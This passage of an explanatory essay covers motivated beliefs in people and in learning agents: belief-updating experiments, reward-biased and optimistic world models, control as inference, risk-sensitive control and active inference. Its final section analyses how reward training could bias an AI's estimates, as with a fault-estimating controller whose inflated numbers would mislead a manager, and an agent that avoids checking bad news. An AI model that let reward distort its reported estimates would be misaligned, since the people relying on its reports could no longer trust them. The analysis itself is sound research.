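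Drobner measured how much more people changed their expected rank for each additional rank of change that Bayes' rule required. Among people who wouldn't learn their rank, the figure was 0.67 for good news and 0.08 for bad news. Among those who would, it was 0.53 for good news and 0.65 for bad news, which was not a significant difference.

The bias was subtler than it looks from the contrast between 0.67 and 0.08. The 0.08 means that people responded to bad news by about the same amount whether it was strong or weak, not that they ignored it. By Drobner's estimates, bad news that should have moved them by 0.6 ranks moved them by 0.36, while equally strong good news moved them by 0.44. Neither group's average estimate after the news differed significantly from the Bayesian one.

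Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of Drobner's results and then checked whether participants had understood the feedback. Beating a group member rules out last place and losing to one rules out first, yet 87 of the 200 participants gave some probability to a rank their feedback had ruled out. Without these participants, the gap between good and bad news among people who wouldn't learn their rank fell from 0.59 to 0.30 and was no longer statistically significant. Batmanov and Grigoryeva say this doesn't invalidate the main result, partly because the smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect. But confusion may account for some of the apparent optimism.

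A long wait to learn the truth doesn't seem to prevent the bias. *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants learned their true rank four weeks after the initial feedback. They still gave bad news less weight than good news.

### Forgetting unwelcome feedback

Someone who accepts bad news today may not retain it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave people in Bonn an intelligence test and placed each of them in a group of ten. They estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group, learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three other members, and estimated again. Because the three were chosen at random, people with the same rank could get different news.

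Immediately after the feedback, good news raised people's estimates by about 11 percentage points and bad news lowered them by about 14. Other participants gave their second estimate a month later. Good news had still raised their estimates by 11 points, but bad news had lowered them by only 4. People who got no feedback didn't become more confident over the month, so time alone doesn't explain why bad news had less effect after a month.

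Memory probably helps people reach conclusions they want. Zimmermann asked another 118 people, a month after their feedback, how many of the three comparisons had gone in their favour. Of those with good news, 91% answered correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad news. Twenty minutes after the feedback, all but one had remembered it. A quarter of the people with bad news said they didn't recall the feedback, compared with 4% of those with good news. That answer earned nothing, whereas a guess could have earned them 2 euros. People with bad news also remembered less about the intelligence test as a whole, but not about unrelated parts of the session.

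A much larger payment for correct answers improved recall, so the memories were not completely lost. Warning people also helped. When Zimmermann told participants straight after the feedback that they would have to estimate their rank accurately in a month, bad news still lowered their estimates by about 16 points when the time came. Zimmermann's participants could act on the incentive because they had a month to keep the feedback in mind, whereas Engelmann and colleagues' participants saw the patterns only briefly.

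Forgetting also filters evidence, but a person could correct for it. If good and bad news are equally common, and people can't recall 25% of the bad and 4% of the good, then someone who can't remember her feedback should put the chance that it was bad at about 86%. The self-aware person in Bénabou and Tirole's model reasons this way, which keeps her estimate unbiased. Zimmermann's participants seem not to have done so, since their confidence largely recovered, although Zimmermann notes that the experiment wasn't designed to measure how far people allow for their own forgetting.

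It is unclear how general this pattern is. Zimmermann cites a study by Huffman and colleagues in which store managers remembered bad feedback too favourably. Cordes and colleagues found motivated memory among participants who considered the task relevant to their self-image. But Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, in *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, gave people feedback on verbal and mathematical tests and found that its effects a week later were "not well-explained by motivated reasoning".

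### When people fail to allow for selection

People's wishes may affect how well they correct for evidence that someone else has selected. In experiments in Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism*, one person decided what to disclose to another, who therefore had reason to be suspicious of anything left out. An employee whose manager passes on only praise, for example, should take silence as a bad sign. Compared with how they treated neutral facts, people were less suspicious when the suspicious interpretation threatened their self-image, but no more suspicious when it flattered them.

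People don't seem to correct for their own biases later. Möbius and colleagues found that changes in people's confidence affected whether they entered a competition, and that the effect was about the same size for people whose updating was more biased and less biased. If people with a strong bias had known about it, they could have discounted their confidence before entering. The researchers conclude that people can't undo their biases when they make a decision.

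### Whether uneven scrutiny can be rational

People tend to accept arguments that fit their beliefs and look for faults in those that don't. Edwards and Smith (1996) described this idea as already widely accepted. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that this behavior can be rational. Looking for a flaw in a study takes time, and a reader is more likely to find one in a study whose conclusion she has reason to doubt. If she finds a flaw, she knows to discount the study, so she may learn more by spending her time on such studies.

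This is a good defence of how she chooses what to check, but she still has to account for that choice when she weighs the evidence. Suppose she has ten studies that support a policy she favours and ten that oppose it, and that serious flaws are equally common on both sides. She checks only the opposing studies and finds serious flaws in four. If she counts ten sound studies against six, she is treating the unchecked ones as though they had passed. She should expect about four of the supporting studies to be flawed too, which leaves about six sound studies on each side.

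Dorst has a further argument that this example doesn't address. A reader who searches a study for a flaw and finds none may not know whether the study is sound or she has missed something, so she can't be sure how confident she should be. Dorst calls such evidence ambiguous. He proves that someone with ambiguous evidence can take a series of steps, each of which she should expect to make her more accurate, and her beliefs can still drift in a direction she could have predicted. The averaging rule doesn't apply because it assumes she always knows what her evidence supports.

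Dorst tested this with word puzzles. A coin flip decided whether people saw a string of letters that could be completed to make a word or one that couldn't. Those who found a word knew how the coin had landed, while those who found none were unsure. For one group heads meant there was a word, and for the other tails did. The two groups' average confidence in heads diverged, though the coin was fair for both.

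Dorst's argument shows that beliefs can drift predictably without the reasoner being at fault, but the resulting estimates can still be wrong. If a group's average confidence in heads rises above 50% while half the coins land heads, the group is badly calibrated.

Wishes also play no role in the argument. It supports closer scrutiny of claims a person has reason to doubt, and she may have no reason to doubt a claim she merely dislikes. In Zimmermann's experiment, chance decided which of two people with the same rank got bad news, and even people who had started out pessimistic about their rank remembered good news better than bad news.

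## Learning algorithms that tilt the world model toward reward by design

People's wishes distort their estimates unintentionally. Some engineers deliberately build a similar distortion into artificial agents, because an agent that is too pessimistic about an option never tries it and so never learns that it was wrong. In other designs, the distortion is a side effect of mathematics that the designers chose for a different reason. Many of these agents also keep an undistorted estimate.

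### How an agent gets stuck with a pessimistic model

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines every day. Machine A pays one coin on 50% of pulls and machine B on 70%. The agent has to learn these rates, and it uses maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the model that makes the observations most probable. For a slot machine, the estimated rate is the share of pulls that paid.

B happens to pay on only one of its first four pulls, so the agent estimates its rate at 25% and plays A from then on. Its estimate for A settles at 50%, but its estimate for B stays at 25% because it never pulls B again. If B had paid on all four pulls, the agent would have kept playing it and learned that its true rate was 70%. The agent therefore corrects estimates that are too high but keeps some that are too low.

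Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Feldbaum described this difficulty in 1960 as the "dual control problem". Mandl showed in 1974 that an agent can safely estimate a model and act on it if any two candidate models predict different results for every action, because every action then helps identify the true model. Slot machines fail this condition, because pulling A reveals nothing about B. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the only consequences the agent is sure to learn are those of the actions it settles on.

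Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that the remaining error has a direction. Let $p$ be the true model, $\hat\theta$ the model the agent settles on and $\pi$ the policy that looks best under $\hat\theta$. Write $J$ for the average reward of a policy and $J^*$ for the best average reward available. Then

$$J^*(\hat\theta) = J(\hat\theta, \pi) = J(p, \pi) \le J^*(p).$$

The middle step holds because the agent correctly predicts the results of its own behaviour. It therefore expects the reward it actually gets, which can't exceed the best reward available. In the long run, if the agent misjudges how well it could do, its estimate must be too low.

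This pessimism is a selection effect, because the agent chooses which machine to observe based on the reward it expects. An agent that used Bayes' rule with a sound prior would allow for bad luck, and its estimates for abandoned machines would be right on average, though it could still abandon the better machine.

### Adding a reward term to the estimate

Kumar and Becker's remedy was to bias the estimate the other way. Their method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, picks the model that maximizes

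$$\alpha\, J^*(\theta) - \sum_i n_i\, D(\hat p_i \,\|\, \theta_i).$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the plain estimate for action $i$, based on $n_i$ observations, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between it and the proposed model. The first term favours models in which the agent could earn a lot of reward, and the second penalizes models that fit the data badly. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

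Suppose the agent has pulled A 1,000 times, with a payout rate of 50%, and B four times. With $\alpha = 10$, the best model that favours B puts B's rate at 74%. It gains 7.36 from the reward term and loses 2.05 for fitting the four pulls badly, for a score of 5.31. The best model that favours A scores only 5.01, because exaggerating A's rate by much would fit the 1,000 pulls badly. The agent therefore tries B again. Once it has pulled B 1,000 times and won 700 coins, the same $\alpha$ raises its estimate of B's rate only from 70% to 70.2%.

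The weight $\alpha$ must grow without limit, because a longer run of bad luck takes a larger weight to overcome. With $\alpha = 5$, the model that favours A would win by 2.50 to 2.01, and the agent would never return to B. But $\alpha$ must also grow more slowly than the amount of data, so that its weight per observation shrinks to zero. If $\alpha$ rose by one with every pull of B, the agent would go on believing that B pays 84% of the time, however often it played. Kumar and Becker proved that when both conditions hold, the agent's long-run average reward is the best possible.

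Mete and colleagues proved the stronger result that, with a weight proportional to the logarithm of time, the total reward an agent loses while learning also grows only logarithmically. In their simulations, the method lost less reward than two leading alternatives. But the guarantee needs a weight that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, which an agent wouldn't normally know in advance.

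This agent still has an unbiased estimate, at least in the sense that reward doesn't affect how the agent calculates it. The agent stores its counts and needs the unbiased 25% to measure how badly the 74% fits. An engineer could read both numbers, but the agent acts on the 74%.

An equivalent description of the method sounds less like wishful thinking. The agent scores each policy, 5.31 for playing B and 5.01 for playing A, and follows the higher-scoring one. An observer who sees only its choices couldn't tell whether it believes B pays 74%, or believes B pays 25% and values trying things out. Economists have the same difficulty telling whether a gambler expects to win or likes risk, but an engineer can find out which is true of the agent by reading its code.

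### Optimistic World Models

Finding the best reward-biased model is practical for slot machines but not for a neural network that has to predict a video game. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, adapted the method to such networks. They started with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from recorded play and then trains its policy on imagined play generated by that model. Ordinarily, only the recordings train the model's predictions. The new version adds a second training signal from imagination,

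$$L = -\alpha \sum_t A_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \eta \sum_t H_t.$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected an imagined game went from step $t$. Minimizing $L$ makes the imagined next state $s_{t+1}$ more likely after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ if the game went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse. The last term rewards entropy $H_t$, which discourages overly certain predictions of the next state.

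The first term has the same form as the one that trains DreamerV3's policy, but uses the probability of the next state instead of the probability of an action. Policy training makes an action more likely if it led to a good result, and this term likewise raises the world model's predicted probability of a next state that led to a good result, even if that state came about by luck.

The test was Atari100K, which allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. The optimistic version averaged 152.68%, against 97.45% for DreamerV3. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of that gain. The typical run improved greatly in Up N Down, but in Krull the mean score doubled while the median fell, so a few exceptional runs must have produced the increase. The optimistic version had the higher mean in 14 games,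 DreamerV3 had the higher mean in 11, and both scored zero in Freeway.

The gains are easier to explain in games where rewards are rare, because that is where an agent is most likely to give up too soon. In Private Eye, the optimistic version scored almost twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million samples. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score with less play. The same change to another agent, STORM, raised its average from 75.90% to 80.68%, and STORM began to score in Freeway. Optimism may not explain all of the improvement, because the entropy term also improved performance.

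Mete and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.0001 throughout training. In their version, $\alpha$ is already a weight per observation, so in theory it should shrink to zero, and they acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple. But if a transition has a true chance of 10% and a payoff one unit above the alternative, and recorded and imagined play count equally, this small weight would raise the modelled chance to only 10.001%. The tilt can matter more where the agent has little real experience to counteract it. With a weight of 0.1, performance collapsed on a sparse-reward balancing task.

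Unlike the slot-machine agent, this one has no second, unbiased model. The same network learns from both signals, and the policy trains only on imagined games from the tilted model. An engineer could still train an unbiased model from the recordings of real play. The tilted model stays close to the facts because the agent keeps playing, and new recordings correct predictions that were too optimistic.

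### Control as inference

A different line of work turns the choice of actions into a question about probability, namely what an agent probably did, given that it succeeded. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how this works. The designer adds an imaginary event, "success", to each step and sets its probability to $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them takes care of that. The agent then assumes that every step succeeds and infers its actions by Bayes' rule. A sequence of states and actions $\tau$ gets the probability

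$$P(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto P(\tau)\, e^{\sum_t r_t},$$

which is the exponential tilt of the wishful thinker, applied to whole histories.

In a world without chance, this works well, because only the actions can vary and the tilt falls entirely on them. In a world with chance, it also changes the believed results of each action. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the inferred value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

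$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right],$$

where an ordinary calculation would use the plain average $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$.

A gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of nothing has an average payoff of 0.1. The formula scores it at $\log(0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99) = 5.40$, higher than a sure payoff of 5. When it conditions on success, the agent puts the probability of the jackpot at 99.6%.

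We can explain these numbers by counting cases. If we subtract 10 from every payoff, the jackpot is worth 0 and always counts as a success. In a million plays of the gamble, 10,000 win the jackpot. Each of the 990,000 losing plays has a small chance of counting as a success ($e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000), which adds about 45 more. Nearly all the successes are therefore jackpots. A million sure payoffs of 5 produce only about 6,700 successes, so the gamble looks like the better way to succeed.

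The 99.6% is the correct probability that the jackpot occurred, given that things turned out well. It becomes wishful only when the agent uses it as a forecast. Levine describes an agent that does this as assuming it has some control over chance. Such an agent would take a risky action and count on the bad outcomes not happening.

The remedy is to let the inference change the actions but not the world. In the usual approach, called variational inference, the agent looks for the distribution over histories closest to the one above, within a family that the designer specifies. If every member of that family has to use the true starting state and the true transition probabilities, only the policy can change. The value then becomes

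$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

and the gamble scores 0.1. These agents choose at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^Q$, so the first version would take the gamble about 60% of the time and the corrected one about once in 135 choices.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, connect the two versions with an adjustable parameter. Setting it to zero gives the corrected agent, which cares only about averages. Moving it in one direction makes the agent increasingly fond of risk, with the agent that conditions on success as the limit. On a scale where that limit is 1, the agent starts to prefer the gamble to the sure 5 at about 0.92. Moving the parameter in the other direction makes the agent cautious.

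Both versions keep an unbiased world model, because the calculation takes the true transition probabilities as input. The first version computes a tilted forecast from these probabilities and plans with it, while the corrected version never uses one.

### A model that weights histories by their return

Mismatched No More, the optimistic method by Eysenbach and colleagues mentioned earlier alongside value-equivalent models, also treats reward as the probability of success. It uses this idea to train the world model and the policy on the same objective.

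In a one-step version, let $p$ be the true probability of each outcome, $q$ the model's probability and $R$ the payoff, which must be positive. Then for any model,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log R + \log\frac{p}{q}\right].$$

The left side is the logarithm of the average payoff the agent will really get. The right side is what it expects from its model after a change to the reward. The term $\log(p/q)$ is a penalty for outcomes that the model makes likelier than they are. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for tasks of any length, any policy and any model. They also prove that the model with the highest right side is

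$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')},$$

which weights each possible history by its return. A history that pays twice as much as another becomes twice as likely relative to it, so the tilt is proportional to the payoff instead of exponential.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 1% and a reward of 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.99. The best model puts the chance of the large reward at about 50%. An agent that combined this model with the ordinary reward would expect 50.7, about 25 times the true average. With the modification, the large reward becomes $\log 100 + \log(0.01/0.5025) = 0.69$, and the small one also becomes 0.69. This equals the logarithm of 1.99, so the optimism cancels out. In longer tasks, the simple version of the bound can fall below the true value but not above it.

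The true probabilities are unknown, so a third network, a classifier, learns to tell real transitions from the model's. The classifier's odds that a transition is real are an estimate of $p/q$. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect.

In a ten-by-ten grid with a distant goal, random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally often. The learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one with the true model. On a simulated robot task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the gripper before the gripper touched it. This was physically wrong, but it may have made the task easier to discover. In another grid test, the optimistic model didn't slow learning on unrelated tasks.

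In robot simulations, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the penalty hurt performance because it discouraged the agent from exploring. They therefore kept the optimistic model but trained the policy on the ordinary reward, which removes the protection against overstated values. On one task, opening a drawer, the agent's value estimates were still more accurate than those of a standard agent whose model was trained only for accuracy. The standard agent's values had become very large, possibly because its policy had learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

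This agent has no separate unbiased model, but it has the information needed to build one. Multiplying the model's probability by the classifier's odds recovers the true probability, in the example $0.5025 \times 0.0199 = 0.01$. With the modified reward, the policy effectively makes this correction. In the robot simulations, the classifier still helps train the model, but the policy doesn't use it.

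### State estimates that depend on the costs

The tilts so far affect predictions about the future. In risk-sensitive control, costs also affect the estimate of the current state. The mathematician Peter Whittle developed much of this theory. A risk-sensitive controller minimizes the average of an exponential of its total cost, whereas the captain in the first section minimized the average cost. A cautious controller gives extra weight to possibilities with high costs, and a risk-seeking controller to those with low costs.

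The captain's filter put the boat 14 metres right of the line, with an error variance of 0.8. Suppose the cost of being off course grows with the square of the distance. The controller should then act as if the boat were at

$$\tilde x = \frac{\hat x}{1 - \kappa v},$$

where $\hat x = 14$ is the filter's estimate, $v = 0.8$ is its variance, and $\kappa$ combines the captain's caution with the cost of being off course. If $\kappa = 0.25$, a cautious captain steers as if the boat were 17.5 metres off the line. A captain who is equally fond of risk has $\kappa = -0.25$ and steers as if it were 11.7 metres off. With perfect instruments, $v$ would be zero and both would use the true position. If the cautious captain were five times as cautious, the formula would give no finite position at all.

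Separation fails here because a captain with a different destination would need a different estimate from the same readings. The cautious captain's estimate is shifted towards what she fears, so dependence on goals doesn't always produce optimism. Ito and Kashima mention that either kind of shift can be useful, because cautious policies cope better with disturbances and risk-seeking ones help an agent to explore.

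*iRiSC* (2021), which applies the theory to nonlinear systems, describes Whittle's method for solving the general problem. He defined a "past stress" and a "future stress" for each possible position of the boat. The past stress combines how badly that position fits the readings with the costs along the route that would have led there. The future stress covers the costs still to come. The controller finds the position that balances the two and acts as if the boat were there. Past costs matter because the captain never saw the boat's exact course and so doesn't know how high they were.

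According to *Stagewise Newton Method for Dynamic Game Control with Imperfect State Observation* (2022), in the linear case the past stress calculation can be read as a run of the Kalman filter, and the future stress calculation as a value function. In the one-step boat example, the unbiased estimate of 14 metres is still an input. Over many steps, the past stress includes the running costs, so the controller no longer holds the unbiased estimate, though a standard filter run on the same readings would produce it.

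### Preferences written as prior beliefs

Active inference is a theory of how brains work, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that engineers have also used to build artificial agents. An active inference agent has prior beliefs about what it will observe, and it acts to make its observations match them. Some of these beliefs describe what it wants, so it needs no separate reward. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* turns returns into such beliefs by making the prior probability of an outcome proportional to an exponential of its return. Outcomes worth 2, 1 and 0 would get prior probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A review of a textbook by Parr and colleagues, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes them as writing that such an individual has "an implicit *optimism bias*".

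Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two approaches differ mainly in how they represent goals. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds success as an extra variable. Active inference builds the goals into the model itself, so the model tends to predict that the agent will get what it wants.

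Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, built a small agent to bring a block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface. Its model included a spring pulling the block to the target and a damper slowing it down, neither of which existed. The agent therefore expected the block to move as if the spring were there. Its sensor readings differed from this expectation, and a simple reflex pushed the block to reduce the difference, with roughly the effect the spring would have had. The agent reached the target even though its estimates of position and speed were very inaccurate.

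A simplified calculation shows why the error was useful. Suppose the block is 10 metres from the target, and the agent gives equal weight to its sensors and to its expectation of being at the target. It then estimates 5 metres, and the 5-metre gap between the sensor reading and the estimate produces the push. If it used only its sensors, it would correctly estimate 10 metres, there would be no gap, and it would do nothing. Baltieri and Buckley say that such an agent would be "a simple mirror of its world". But this follows from a design in which only prediction errors cause movement. The captain's controller stores the target separately, so it can act on an accurate estimate.

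Baltieri and Buckley also added an outside force that neither kind of agent had in its model. The force pushed agents with a standard filter and controller away from the target, while the active inference agents held their position. Baltieri and Buckley attribute this stability to integral control, in which the corrective force keeps growing for as long as an error lasts. Engineers can add integral control to a conventional design without biasing its estimates. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do well with wrong estimates, but not that it needs them.

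Critics object that the theory blurs the distinction between beliefs and desires, which explanations of behaviour need. According to *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world comes to fit them. A single prediction that serves as both a belief and a desire can't be simply right or wrong.

Defenders of active inference mainly reply that the mathematics still contains both beliefs and desires, even if it calls them both beliefs. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue along these lines in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* and distinguish between forms of the theory. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes using the framework to study AI systems, identifies both in models of decision-making. The agent's beliefs are its probabilities for the hidden state of the world, given what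 it has observed, and its desires are its prior preferences over future observations.

The recipe for turning returns into probabilities supports this reply. The agent scores a plan partly by the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities of the outcomes it predicts. In the example above, the logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original returns of 2, 1 and 0 with 2.41 subtracted from each. Because the same constant is subtracted every time, ranking plans by this average is the same as ranking them by expected return. The "prior belief" therefore serves as a utility function, and the agent can want the best outcome without expecting it. The rest of the score rewards plans that would teach the agent about the hidden state.

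In this form of the theory, the agent keeps an unbiased estimate of the present and an unbiased forecast of what each plan would lead to. The block-pushing agent has neither. Its goal already influences its estimate of the block's position, and only the raw sensor readings are unaffected. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) shows that another form is a special case of control as inference, in which the agent conditions on success. Unless the designer holds the transition probabilities fixed, that form can have the same bias that made a 1% jackpot look almost certain.

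Some defenders reject the demand to separate beliefs from desires. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the separation is unnecessary and treats desire as a kind of inference. That would answer the critics, but an engineer still wouldn't know whether a particular agent's forecasts are accurate. Even in versions of active inference that keep the two separate, preferences could affect what the agent learns by steering it towards some experiences rather than others. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), researchers have largely overlooked how the choice of preferences affects inference and learning in these agents.

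## Whether ordinary training could bias a world model unintentionally

Engineers designed the optimistic agents in the previous section to overestimate their prospects. Most training has no such aim, but it could still bias an agent's estimates of the facts if reward changes the part of the network that produces them. The risk depends on which training signals affect these estimates and on what would correct any errors in them.

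### Which training signals reach the estimates

Suppose a network's only task is to forecast, each morning, the probability $q$ that a machine has a fault. The result $x$ is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. A simple training rule moves the forecast by a small fraction of $x - q$, regardless of how much a fault would cost. If faults occur on a share $p$ of days, the average move is proportional to $p - q$, which is zero only when the forecast is right.

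In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski explains why learning from reward is harder than learning from prediction errors. A prediction error shows which way to adjust the prediction. A reward of 5 points doesn't show whether another action would have earned 10, or which earlier step led to the reward. Demski argues that agents therefore learn to act by first learning to predict. In actor-critic methods, for example, a "critic" learns to predict future reward, and an "actor" learns to prefer actions that raise the critic's prediction. Prediction errors correct the critic, and only the actor learns to seek reward.

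At the other extreme, engineers can train a single network to map observations to actions using reward alone. This training never compares the network's internal estimates with the facts, so they stay accurate only to the extent that accuracy increases reward. Many agents fall between these extremes. DreamerV3 ordinarily trains its world model on recordings and uses imagined reward to train only its policy.

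Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, then tune it on reward, for example for correct solutions or for answers that people like. Tuning usually changes the same weights that store what the model learned from prediction. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that tuning works only if the pretrained model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability, since a response the model never produces can't earn reward. This requirement offers little protection against bias, because a model trained on human writing already gives some probability to overconfident forecasts.

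### When a wrong estimate earns more reward

Reward training can make an estimate less accurate even when everyone wants it to be accurate. Suppose a controller estimates the chance of a fault, and a fixed rule stops the machine only if the estimate exceeds 0.5. Stopping a sound machine costs 300 dollars, and running a faulty one costs 700. If the chance of a fault is $p$, running costs $700p$ on average and stopping costs $300(1-p)$, so stopping is cheaper when $p$ is above 0.3. Training the controller to reduce these costs can therefore push its estimate above 0.5 when the true chance is only 0.4.

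When the true chance of a fault is 0.4, an accurate controller reports 0.4 and lets the machine run, at an average cost of 280 dollars. A controller that reported 0.51 would stop the machine, at an average cost of 180 dollars. If reward training can change the estimate but not the rule for stopping, it will favour the second controller. The simplest adjustment multiplies the estimated odds of a fault by 7/3, so a true chance of 0.3 becomes an estimate of 0.5. Likewise, 0.1 becomes 0.21, 0.4 becomes 0.61 and 0.8 becomes 0.90. This makes the machine stop on exactly the right days, although it also makes every estimate too high.

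The controller's error is pessimistic, and it doesn't come from anyone wanting faults. If a rule launched a product only when its estimated chance of success exceeded 0.5, but launching was worthwhile above 0.3, the same training pressure would inflate the estimate, and the error would look like wishful thinking. In both cases, training moves the estimate towards values that trigger the better action.

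One could object that the controller's number is now a stop signal on an odd scale rather than an estimate. This makes no difference if only the machine uses the number, but a manager who used it to order spare parts would plan for 61 faults in 100 days when they should expect 40.

If training can also change the rule, it can lower the threshold to 0.3. Accurate estimates then earn as much reward as any others, so there is no pressure to distort them. But if reward trains the rule and the estimate at the same time, each may make part of the correction. If both move by equal steps in log-odds, they would meet at about 0.40. The machine would then estimate a true 0.3 as 0.40 and stop above 0.40. Every decision would be right, so reward would not bring the estimate back to 0.3. Prediction training would, and the threshold could then fall to 0.3 too.

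Prediction training helps less if the rule stays fixed. Suppose training also penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true chance and the reported one, at 1,000 dollars a unit, and can adjust each estimate separately. Reporting a true 0.4 as just over 0.5 costs about 20 dollars in accuracy penalties and saves 100. Reporting a true 0.32 that way costs 66 and saves only 20. Training would leave estimates below about 0.35 alone and raise those between 0.35 and 0.5 to just over 0.5. Even with a penalty a hundred times larger, it would still raise a true 0.49, because the divergence is so small.

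Bénabou and Tirole's model of confidence has a similar structure. The person can't change how unpleasant the effort will feel when the time comes, so a flattering belief about her talent compensates for this. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes an evolutionary version in which simulated agents act selfishly on the payoffs they believe they face. Evolution can alter those beliefs, and in less competitive environments false beliefs survive and make the agents cooperate. An agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could do better in the short term by exploiting its neighbours.

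### Reinforcement in the wrong part of the mind

Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* proposes that human wishful thinking arises when reward trains parts of the brain that should only work out the facts. If you visit lion country and a lion mauls you, your brain should make you less likely to plan such a trip again. But if your visual cortex learned in the same way, the misery of seeing a lion would teach it not to recognize lions, and you would fail to avoid the next one. Alexander infers that the brain protects vision from this kind of learning.

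Many tasks involve acting in order to find something out, such as turning your head to check a yellowish blob, or opening a budgeting program when you suspect you are behind on your taxes. People do put off opening the budgeting program. Alexander speculates that the brain handles taxes and politics partly with circuits that learn from reward. It can't rely on those circuits entirely, or people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter would convince them otherwise. But even a small influence from reward could teach people not to check.

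In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes imagines a camper called Ned who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If Ned's brain then adjusted every connection to make such a bad event less likely, he would become less keen on camping, which is useful. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes when something scuttles, or to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes says that real brains avoid this by training different parts on different signals, with early sensory processing learning only from prediction.

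The example depends on the bad event being Ned's fright, which comes from recognizing the spider. If the bad event were a bite, the same learning rule could make him quicker to recognize spiders, since recognizing them would help him avoid bites. Engineers usually calculate reward from results outside the network, such as the score in a game, so an agent can't escape a loss by failing to notice it. The danger is greater if the reward depends on the agent's own assessment of its situation.

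Several of Alexander's readers raised similar objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One reader, Fox, pointed out that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and an agent needs to know about the lion to choose correctly. Accurate beliefs therefore earn the most reward, and reward could in principle train vision to recognize lions. Other readers suggested that people deceive themselves about taxes because the consequences take years, while the consequences of ignoring a lion are immediate.

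Alexander replied with the example of someone who buys Bitcoin, checks its price every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and misreading them carries no later penalty. Yet nobody starts seeing red arrows as green. This is good evidence that something other than eventual reward keeps human vision accurate. It could be separate training, as Alexander believes, though he also allows that reward might shape vision only through broad principles, so that learning to misread this arrow would damage the rest of a person's vision. An artificial network that uses the same weights for many images would have some of that second protection even if the whole network were trained by reward.

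### How desires could reach beliefs through attention

In Byrnes's fuller account, reward can bias the world model without changing it directly. Prediction errors train the model, but desires control what people look at and think about, and so determine which errors they encounter. In a comment on John Wentworth's *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Byrnes describes planning as a search for thoughts that seem good. If a possibility is unpleasant, the search will naturally find the strategy of not thinking about it. Byrnes regards this as an unavoidable side effect of an algorithm that otherwise works very well. Anxiety partly counteracts it by forcing attention onto a problem, as an itch does, and companies counteract it by paying a team to find flaws in their plans.

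An artificial agent wouldn't necessarily learn to avoid bad news. Suppose an unopened letter contains a bill for 100 dollars with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so an accurate critic values the situation at −50. If the agent opens the letter, the value rises to 0 or falls to −100 with equal probability. The average change is zero, as the averaging rule requires, so the actor gains nothing by leaving the letter closed, and it does better to open it if early payment reduces the bill.

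Now suppose the critic already underestimates the chance of a bill, putting it at 0.2, for a value of −20. Opening the letter lowers the value by 30 on average, so actor-critic training would discourage it. The agent then leaves the letter closed and stays optimistic until the outcome becomes known anyway. Avoidance can therefore preserve an optimistic error, but it doesn't create one in this example. People may be more vulnerable because reading the letter is unpleasant in itself, as hearing a diagnosis is for the patients in Kőszegi's model.

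In his own post, Wentworth questions the popular view that people deceive themselves to persuade others. Someone playing a computer game at 10 pm finds reasons to stay up later, even though there is nobody to convince. People also invent excuses when an apology would plainly serve them better. He accepts that the social explanation fits some cases, such as a man who is hours late to collect his partner and persuades himself that he was justified.

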